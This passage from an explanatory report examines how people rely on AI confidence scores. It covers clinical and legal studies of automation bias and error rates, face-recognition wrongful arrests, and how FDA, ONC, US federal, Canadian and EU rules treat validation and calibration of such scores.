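The results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people also need a way to find the right answer once they doubt the AI's. A pharmacist who sees a low score can check the drug's label, but a patient might only replace the AI's answer with a worse one.

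Low scores may be more useful than high ones. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with AI suggestions. The clinicians agreed less with suggestions scored below 90% than with unscored ones, and spent longer on them. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on agreement or time. The researchers report that accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores, a very small difference. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of these results.

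### Choosing what to show

If scores are useful mainly when low, an office could show a warning below a threshold and nothing above it. Officers would not have to read a score on every file, but they might take the absence of a warning as approval. If the office also hides the tool's answer, officers might take the missing answer as a "no", as the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues may have done.

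A frequency may be easier to use than a percentage. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 laypeople whether 15 skin images showed cancer, then showed them AI suggestions, 12 of which were right. People who saw the AI's confidence as a frequency switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher, but people who saw a percentage did not. The frequency did not help people resist wrong suggestions. People who saw it switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 when the screen showed no confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

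The wording of the frequency was also complicated. For a confidence of 72%, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of those. Someone who compared 51 with 100 might think the AI was little better than a coin toss. "Of 100 answers like this, 90 were right" is much clearer, and an office could honestly write it only after running a test. Cao and colleagues did not try this wording, so its advantage is still a guess.

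Asking officers for their own decision first leaves a record of what they thought and makes it possible to measure the stricter rates. But it may make people reluctant to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. Participants' accuracy reached only about 50% after they saw the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

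An office can also hide the score from officers and use it only to choose which claims get a closer look. Officers then lose a possible warning, but they cannot rely on the number. This is probably the safest choice for a score that has not passed a test on local claims.

### Testing officers and the tool together

The office should test the displays on its own officers before choosing one. It can assign officers at random to different displays, give them claims with known answers and calculate both rates for each display. It needs about 93 independent decisions on wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share caught. If the tool is wrong on 5% of claims, that takes about 1,860 claims per display, so most offices will have to add known mistakes. The office should add few enough that officers don't start to expect them, and it should use the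 tool's real error rate when it calculates overall accuracy.

People sometimes change an answer just because they look at it again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI help and changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. No group reread the images without AI, so it is unclear how many of those changes the AI caused. An office testing such a tool can avoid this problem by having one group of officers review the same cases twice without it.

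Officers' confidence in their decisions is a poor substitute for measuring how accurate those decisions are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whether or not they saw an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that AI support in detecting early tooth decay made people more confident in their wrong assessments as well as their right ones.

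The results should list corrections and new mistakes separately. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* does this for inexperienced doctors who looked for broken bones in children. With AI help, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. A hospital could then examine the patients in the second group for anything they had in common.

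### Whether human review is enough

An agency may respond to doubts about a score by promising that a person will review every decision. New York's court rules also rely on careful review, but Williams found that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how likely a reviewer is to catch a mistake.

Review can also add mistakes. In the earlier example, the benefits tool gave 600 claims a score of 0.9 or above, and 60 of those answers were wrong. Suppose officers review all 600, catch half of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones. They correct 30 answers but wrongly reject 54, so wrong decisions rise from 60 to 84. A more accurate tool leaves officers fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake.

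Workload also limits what officers can catch. If an officer has three hours for 40 files and a proper check takes 15 minutes, only 12 files can get one. If a proper check catches half of the mistakes and a glance catches none, the officer will catch about 15% of all mistakes, although the agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. That trial did not vary the time limit, so it cannot show how much worse rushed physicians would do.

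Even an officer with plenty of time may miss what the tool leaves out, such as a hardship exemption. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had the information they needed to make each diagnosis, but still missed more treatments when the AI gave no prediction. To catch omissions, officers could list what a letter must contain before they open it. This takes much longer than just reading the letter, so an office that cannot do it for every claim could start with refusals, where someone may lose a benefit because of a missed exemption.

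## What medical regulators require

Whether a medical regulator examines software can also depend on a promise of human review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. But Congress has excluded from that oversight certain software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice.

The FDA may treat two products for lung-cancer doctors very differently, even if one company sells both and calculates their confidence scores in the same way. One product might show a drug that suits the patient, and the other might mark a spot on a scan as cancer, each with "92% confident" beside the finding.

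### When the software is a device

The exclusion is in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding law. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in guidance, which is not binding. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
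2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with information or recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

Small changes can move a product across this line. The table applies the FDA's examples to five versions of the lung-cancer product, assuming the doctor can check the basis for the advice in each.

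| What the product does | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice on using sotorasib that matches the drug's current label | No | It supplies reference information |
| Takes a mutation from an authorised test's report and lists the approved drugs | No | A test result is medical information |
| Reads the patient's raw genetic variants and recommends drugs | Yes | It analyses a pattern |
| Examines a CT scan and marks a nodule as cancer | Yes | It analyses an image |
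| Gives the drug advice directly to patients | Yes | No health professional is involved |

None of the criteria depends on whether the software displays a confidence score or whether that score is accurate. The FDA expects reference material such as guidelines to be validated as accurate, but a badly calibrated confidence score of "92%" beside a well-sourced list of drugs would apparently not, by itself, make the product a device.

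The FDA has become more lenient about scores that predict illness. According to National Law Review, its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms also remain devices, and these seem to include alerts like those from the Epic Sepsis Model.

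A policy of not enforcing the rules is weaker than an exclusion, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could reverse the policy without a new law. The agency made the January changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

The FDA is concerned that automation bias is worse in urgent decisions because clinicians have no time to check the advice. That concern is reasonable, although the trial in Pakistan suggests that having time to check does not fully solve the problem.

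### What the clinician should be able to check

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its label describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients, and to see for which groups the algorithm was untested or gave highly variable results. The software should flag missing or unexpected data for each patient.

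One FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, shows how much detail the agency expects. The developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label gives its purpose, users and patient population. The FDA still considers it a device, because clinicians cannot tell which information the program takes from the record, whether the training and validation cases were independent, or which factors most influenced a recommendation.

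The developer could therefore take this program out of device regulation by disclosing more, without making it more accurate. This gives the developer a useful incentive to disclose, but the developer is also the first to judge whether it has disclosed enough, and doesn't have to ask the FDA before selling the product.

Language models have trouble meeting this criterion. The FDA accepts a general description of the method, such as "AI techniques", but it also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A model can cite the drug label that supports its answer, but it usually cannot show why its confidence is 92% rather than 70%.

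### What the FDA asks of a device

An AI system that reads CT scans is a medical device, so its maker must go through FDA review before selling it. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

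The FDA has also issued binding requirements, called special controls, for some types of device. Section 892.2060 of the federal device regulations covers software that helps clinicians judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer. The maker must show that radiologists perform better with the software, using measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. The test must include enough cases from important subgroups to calculate a confidence interval for each, and the label must summarise the results. These requirements cover much of what a court would want to know. They also require makers to test radiologists and the software together, which few buyers do.

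In January 2025, the FDA issued a broader set of draft recommendations for AI devices. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, including its user interface, data and risks (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, developers should describe the model openly, validate it across representative populations, deal with bias early, and watch for drift once the product is in use. The draft recommends reporting how uncertain the performance estimates are, with separate results for subgroups, and includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary for users. It also recommends that makers explain how they chose any threshold and, if they calibrated the model's output, how they did so.

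The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. Some law firms nonetheless write about it as though it were settled policy. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the "B-list" of documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Even a final version would not be binding, though a device maker that ignored it could expect more questions during review.

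Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, but the decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers readers to the international version of that document.

### What authorised devices disclose

A hospital usually sees only the public summary of what a device's maker submitted to the FDA. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these devices, 93 had no public report of testing at more than one site, and only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

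*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar gaps in a larger set of 692 devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the devices' summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, 81.6% did not give their ages, and fewer than half contained detailed performance results.

The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries omit, so these figures do not show that the devices lacked proper tests. All of these devices also predate the January 2025 draft. But a hospital cannot compare its patients with the people in a test without knowing who those people were. The label "FDA-cleared" is therefore weak evidence that a score will work at that hospital, and the hospital should ask the maker for the full test report.

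### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that rarely change better than AI models, which makers may want to retrain twice a year. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

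The FDA issued final guidance on plans for changes to AI devices in December 2024 and added a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). A further version followed in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers all three routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission. A plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need a new submission.

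For the CT software, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90%, measured on 500 cancers that the developers have never seen. A version that found 465 of the cancers would pass, with a lower limit of about 90.4%, but one that found 460 would fail, with a lower limit of about 89.3%.

The retrained version could pass this test and still change what the score means. Suppose a hospital sends every nodule that scores below 0.9 to a second radiologist. If retraining pushed most scores upwards, fewer nodules would get a second look, even though sensitivity at the maker's threshold had not fallen. A good plan would therefore include a calibration test, and the maker would tell hospitals about each update so they could check their own thresholds.

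### The source attributes rule and its removal

Drug-advice software that avoids FDA review may still come under another federal rule, but only until 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review.

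ONC's HTI-1 rule of 2024 added disclosure duties for predictive tools in certified health record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's broad definition, which covered technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". An AI drug adviser built into a certified record system would probably qualify, whether or not the FDA considered it a device.

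Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, fairness measures, and plans for monitoring. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users should get this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

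The rule required only disclosure, and a tool with poor results could comply by reporting them. It also let developers choose their performance measures, so a hospital might receive an AUROC but no information about calibration. Even so, the rule was the closest thing to a general federal duty to describe how a medical prediction tool had been tested.

ONC has now removed its AI "model card" requirements. It proposed the change in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule known as HTI-5, which would also have dropped 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule came out in October 2026 and drops only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that it takes effect on 28 December, except for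 a few amendments that follow on 1 January.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole, including the parts unrelated to AI, to save $1.55 billion.

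A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than bedside doctors. This is the stronger argument, because somebody at the hospital should read the validation study before the software goes live, even if a pharmacist does not need to reread it before every prescription.

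Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap because the agency does not regulate software that meets its four criteria, so the drug adviser could fall outside both regimes. The nondiscrimination rule would still apply. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools, but it does not require the vendor to publish an error rate.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

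### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

The FDA has a more flexible approach for AI that helps a company show that a drug is safe, effective or properly made. It appeared in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. One of its examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, so that everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants an AI model to identify people who can safely go home. The framework has seven steps:

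1. State the question: which participants do not need to stay in hospital?
2. Define what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

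The risk in the third step depends on the model's influence on the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Here both are high, because the model alone decides who goes home and a mistake could be fatal. Another model checks the amount of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug. An error could still harm patients, but the factory also measures a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence about the model.

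If the evidence falls short at the end, the company can collect more data, introduce safeguards, reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, or try a different model.

The framework is not binding and does not apply to a hospital's own software, but its reasoning would still help a hospital. An AI drug adviser has less influence if a pharmacist checks its every answer against the label than if it fills in prescriptions itself. A system that fills in prescriptions should therefore need much stronger evidence for the same confidence score of 92%.

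### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if an error could cause serious harm. In either case, a certifier called a notified body has to examine the maker's evidence. A general reference tool about sotorasib might fall outside the regulation, but software that listed drugs for a particular patient's mutation would probably be a device. The European Commission proposed easing the classification rules in December 2025.

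The regulation is binding. It requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose and manufacturers to state "the limits of accuracy", but it does not specify how to do this for a confidence score that changes with every patient. Manufacturers must publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and for class III devices, the highest-risk class, so a hospital may find little public evidence about a class IIa tool. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for many medical devices.

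Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that follow older EU law. Some software that supports diagnosis is in class I, the lowest class, so the manufacturer can declare its own compliance without outside review. The British regulator has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter binding duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents, so the British rules currently focus more on how a product performs in use than on how well its manufacturer tested it beforehand.

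### How the rules compare with the Daubert factors

A device that has gone through the strictest of these reviews would answer several of a judge's questions. Software outside them might answer none.

| What a court considers | What medical rules provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required tests for some US devices, and clinical evidence for EU devices | No test before sale for software that escapes device regulation |
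| Peer review and publication | FDA staff or an EU certifier may examine the evidence | No general duty to publish a study |
| Error rate | Sensitivity, specificity and similar measures | The error rate at each level of the score |
| Standards and controls | Quality-management rules and change control plans | Thresholds that a hospital chooses for itself |
| General acceptance | The FDA looks for accepted sources behind the advice | Whether specialists accept the score |
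| Application to the case | An intended population, and sometimes results for subgroups | A general duty to test on local patients |

None of these rules requires a maker to show that findings marked "92% confident" are right about 92% of the time. The January 2025 draft for AI devices comes closest, but it is not binding. Under it, makers would explain how a score was calibrated, which is easier than showing that the score is accurate.

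Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC can be the same whether or not the scores match the real frequency of cancer. Suppose the CT software gives 100 nodules a score of 0.92, of which 70 are cancer, and another 100 a score of 0.40, of which 10 are cancer. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds 70 of the 80 cancers, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and correctly passes 90 of the 120 harmless nodules, a specificity of 75%. Now suppose the maker changes the displayed scores to 0.70 and 0.10, which match the real frequencies. All three measures stay the same, although the first version overstated the chance of cancer by 22 points in one group and 30 in the other. The share of flagged nodules that are cancer, 70%, would reveal the error only if someone compared it with the 0.92 on the screen.

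## What rules for lawyers, police and public agencies require

Lawyers can buy an AI research tool that no regulator has examined, whereas the FDA reviews the maker's evidence before a hospital can buy software that reads CT scans. Lawyers' professional rules make whoever signs a court document responsible for its contents, but they don't require anyone to measure how often the tool is wrong.

### Lawyers and the duty to check

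The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's capabilities and limits, and must check its output as closely as the tool and task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them good reason to trust the results. But a lawyer who has spent a year using a tool to summarise short leases knows little about how well it drafts arguments from a 500-page record. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules and is not itself binding, because each state disciplines its own lawyers.

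The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains Part 161 of the state's court rules, in force since 1 June 2026. Part 161 lets lawyers and parties use AI to prepare court papers and adopts the policy that they should not have to disclose that use. Individual judges may adopt a model rule under which anyone who uses AI must carefully review the paper and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the review took place, and a judge who finds otherwise may impose sanctions.

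Part 161 does not cover evidence, so the rules of evidence would apply if a lawyer offered the printout that marked a benefits claim "false, 92%". Even for briefs, the change is modest. According to NYSBA's *AI and the Courts*, an article by a New York judge, both Part 161 and the courts' interim AI policy largely restate existing duties.

Williams found that New York's rules and guidance repeatedly call for error rates that do not exist. Instructors tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A state bar association report advises legal aid groups to track their own, but the association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Courts and bar groups instead use training, checklists, written policies and human review.

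These procedures are easy to document but can fail unnoticed. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed AI hallucinations even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. New York's court technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff, but its approval covers only whether a tool is technologically safe, not whether it suits a particular legal task.

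Lawyers have good estimates of error rates for the programs that sort millions of documents by relevance in large lawsuits. They label a sample of the documents to estimate how many relevant ones the program missed, and courts have accepted such estimates for more than a decade. Williams argues that the same statistics do not work for AI-written text because every document is unique, and because one invented case in a brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate. The second reason is right, but the first seems too pessimistic, since a firm could check every citation in 100 randomly chosen drafts and report how many were invented.

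### How often legal research tools are wrong

Researchers have measured some error rates for particular products at particular times. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. *VLAIR* (Vals AI, October 2025) compared four products with lawyers on US legal research. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools on state unemployment law. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents, then looked up the citations.

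| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, 2024 versions | Hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time |
| Vals AI | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, July 2025 | 78% to 81% of answers accurate |
| Afane and colleagues | Westlaw and Lexis tools for comparing state laws, published March 2026 | 58% and 64% of answers accurate |
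| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 | About 25% of citations false for the oldest, 1.23% for the best and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |

The best-known figures are the oldest, and they come from versions that the companies have since replaced. Newer versions still make mistakes. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, though one case does not establish an error rate.

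In the Vals study, every AI product scored higher overall than the lawyers, at 74% to 78% against 69%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing their source. But vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the results may over-represent products that do well.

The study by Afane and colleagues is the closest to a benefits office's work. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments. Answering "yes" every time would have been right for half of them, so 58% is a poor result. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key but also reported 596 that were not in it, so an office using it might apply rules that do not exist. The Lexis tool found only 29% of the provisions, which could lead an office to overlook existing rules.

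The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who had missed some provisions. A third tool, which some of the researchers had helped build, scored 83% at first and 92% after they corrected the key. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' real accuracy may be somewhat higher. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so it had less context than the others.

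Liu and colleagues counted as errors only citations to nonexistent cases and citations whose case name and reference did not match. If such errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one at the 1.23% rate, and about a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. The models tested were the defaults for free users, and all are older than the models lawyers can use now.

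Vendors' own tests are newer but less useful. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), written for Thomson Reuters, reports that lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. The article gives no error rate, but it describes a type of error that reviewers can easily miss, in which a true legal statement is attached to a real case that does not support it.

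Software can help check citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a court opinion supported a claim about it. Given the opinion's full text, the best models were right 97% of the time. However, a model had written the test claims, and every model tested still accepted some that had no support. Checking is harder when the software also has to find the case. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the false or misleading citations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 of 55% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. Most briefs contain far fewer errors than that test did, so an even smaller share of warnings would be correct in ordinary use.

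Invented citations may be getting less common in court. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI hallucinations contains 2,334 cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin credits better models and does not think hallucinations are a major problem. But the database includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a misused real case is harder to notice than an invented one.

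None of these results shows whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. A lawyer who sees "92% confident" beside a case summary would still have to read the case.

### Why a face match is only a lead

Police face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close two lists are. Some products display this score as a percentage, but it is not the probability that the two photos show the same person, because that probability also depends on who is in the database.

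If one innocent person in 100,000 resembles a suspect closely enough to score above 99%, a search of 500,000 mug shots will return about five innocent people. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and the software finds the right photo 90% of the time when it is there, each search also returns 0.45 culprits on average. About 8% of the people returned (0.45 of 5.45) are therefore the right person. In a database of 5,000 photos with the same chance of including the culprit, the figure would be 90% (0.45 of 0.50). The scores could be identical in both searches. A blurred image or a partly covered face would make these estimates unreliable.

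*Gatlin v. Welle* concerns a match of this kind. Two men attacked a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and the guard remembered almost nothing. According to MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, a detective uploaded a still from a blurry video to a program that searched the mug shots of hundreds of thousands of people. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin. He spent about two years in jail according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026), or 17 months according to other reports.

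Gatlin has since added Amazon Web Services to the lawsuit, alleging that its Rekognition software was a defective product. Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using the software for criminal investigations. The case is still at the pleading stage, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true. If the claim against Amazon goes ahead, Gatlin's lawyers could ask for the company's test results, which the police may never have seen.

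Many police departments treat a face recognition match only as a lead, so officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Florence, Kentucky, has such a policy, according to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police there arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective also could not rely, at this stage, on qualified immunity, which protects officials from many damages claims.

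A department's own policy protects a wrongly arrested person less than that ruling does. Hennepin County, Minnesota, had a training manual that prohibited identifying anyone by face recognition alone. Police arrested Perryman after a match. Perryman sued, but the court decided that one breach of the manual was not enough to make the county liable (Minnesota Lawyer, 2023).

Some states have turned the principle into law. Washington does not let police use a face recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It also requires vendors to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences between groups. Maryland also requires independent evidence, and it requires prosecutors to disclose the use of face recognition to the defence. Washington's law is stronger on validation because it provides for testing, and a defence lawyer who learns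 of a match still needs an error rate to judge it.

A witness who picks the suspect from a set of photos adds little to a facial recognition match, because the witness is judging the same resemblance as the software. Evidence that the suspect's phone was near the station would add much more. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

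### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have a more detailed rule in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as decisions on benefits. A system can still be high-impact even if an officer approves each decision.

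Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of the data and the possible effects on people, and someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people who receive a negative decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the vendor will not reveal how the system works, the agency can test it by submitting cases and examining the answers.

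But the memorandum sets no maximum error rate and does not specifically require a calibration test. An agency could measure how often decisions were right overall without checking whether those with 92% confidence scores were right more often than those with 70% scores.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Public documents make it hard to tell how many systems met the deadline. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but they do not have to publish the assessments or the test results. A claimant might learn from an inventory that an agency had tested its system, but not how often the system was wrong. The memorandum also creates no right that a claimant could enforce in court.

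### Canada's peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department first answers a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effect | Outside review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide |
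| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide |
| III | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A person |

The experts can come from another public body, a university, a research organisation or a specialist contractor. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Before using the system, it must publish the results of the questionnaire and either the review or a plain-language summary of it.

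This gives the public more than the American memorandum does, and the reviewers can come from outside government. But the directive does not require them to run the system on labelled cases, so their review, like a journal's, may not show how often the scores are wrong.

The department also fills in the questionnaire itself. Suppose a benefits system scores 55% of the maximum for impact, which would put it at Level III. If the department reports enough safeguards, it can deduct 15% of that score, lowering it to about 47% and moving the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Safeguards should count for something, but if the department overstates them, the system could make final decisions without an officer who might have caught its mistakes.

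### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for deciding who gets public benefits and many that police use. The category covers research tools for judges but not those for ordinary law firms. A supplier can avoid the category if its tool only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people, which might exempt software that sorts claimants' documents.

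Article 13 requires the supplier to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also help users interpret the output and, where appropriate, give results for specific groups.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. For some face recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

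Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resistance to errors throughout the system's life. The supplier chooses how to measure accuracy and states the result in the instructions.

None of these articles mentions confidence scores. A supplier could declare that its benefits tool is right 94% of the time and appear to satisfy the wording of Article 15, even if the tool shows 0.99 beside its wrong answers. Articles 13 and 14 provide a better argument that the rules cover these scores. A "92%" displayed on a screen is part of the tool's output, and an officer cannot interpret it correctly without knowing what it measures and how often it is right. Regulators and courts have not yet settled whether the rules cover confidence scores.

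In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) propose requiring AI models to include confidence estimates. They argue that a confidence threshold would help users find and record likely errors, which supports oversight and risk management. This works only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, and they acknowledge that large models often give both similar confidence.

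They also point out that the Act could discourage one way of estimating confidence, which is to train the same model several times and see how much the versions disagree. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Five versions at 3 × 10²⁴ each would take 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a developer might avoid the method to stay below the limit. This seems a minor problem for scores such as semantic entropy, which need extra computation only after training.

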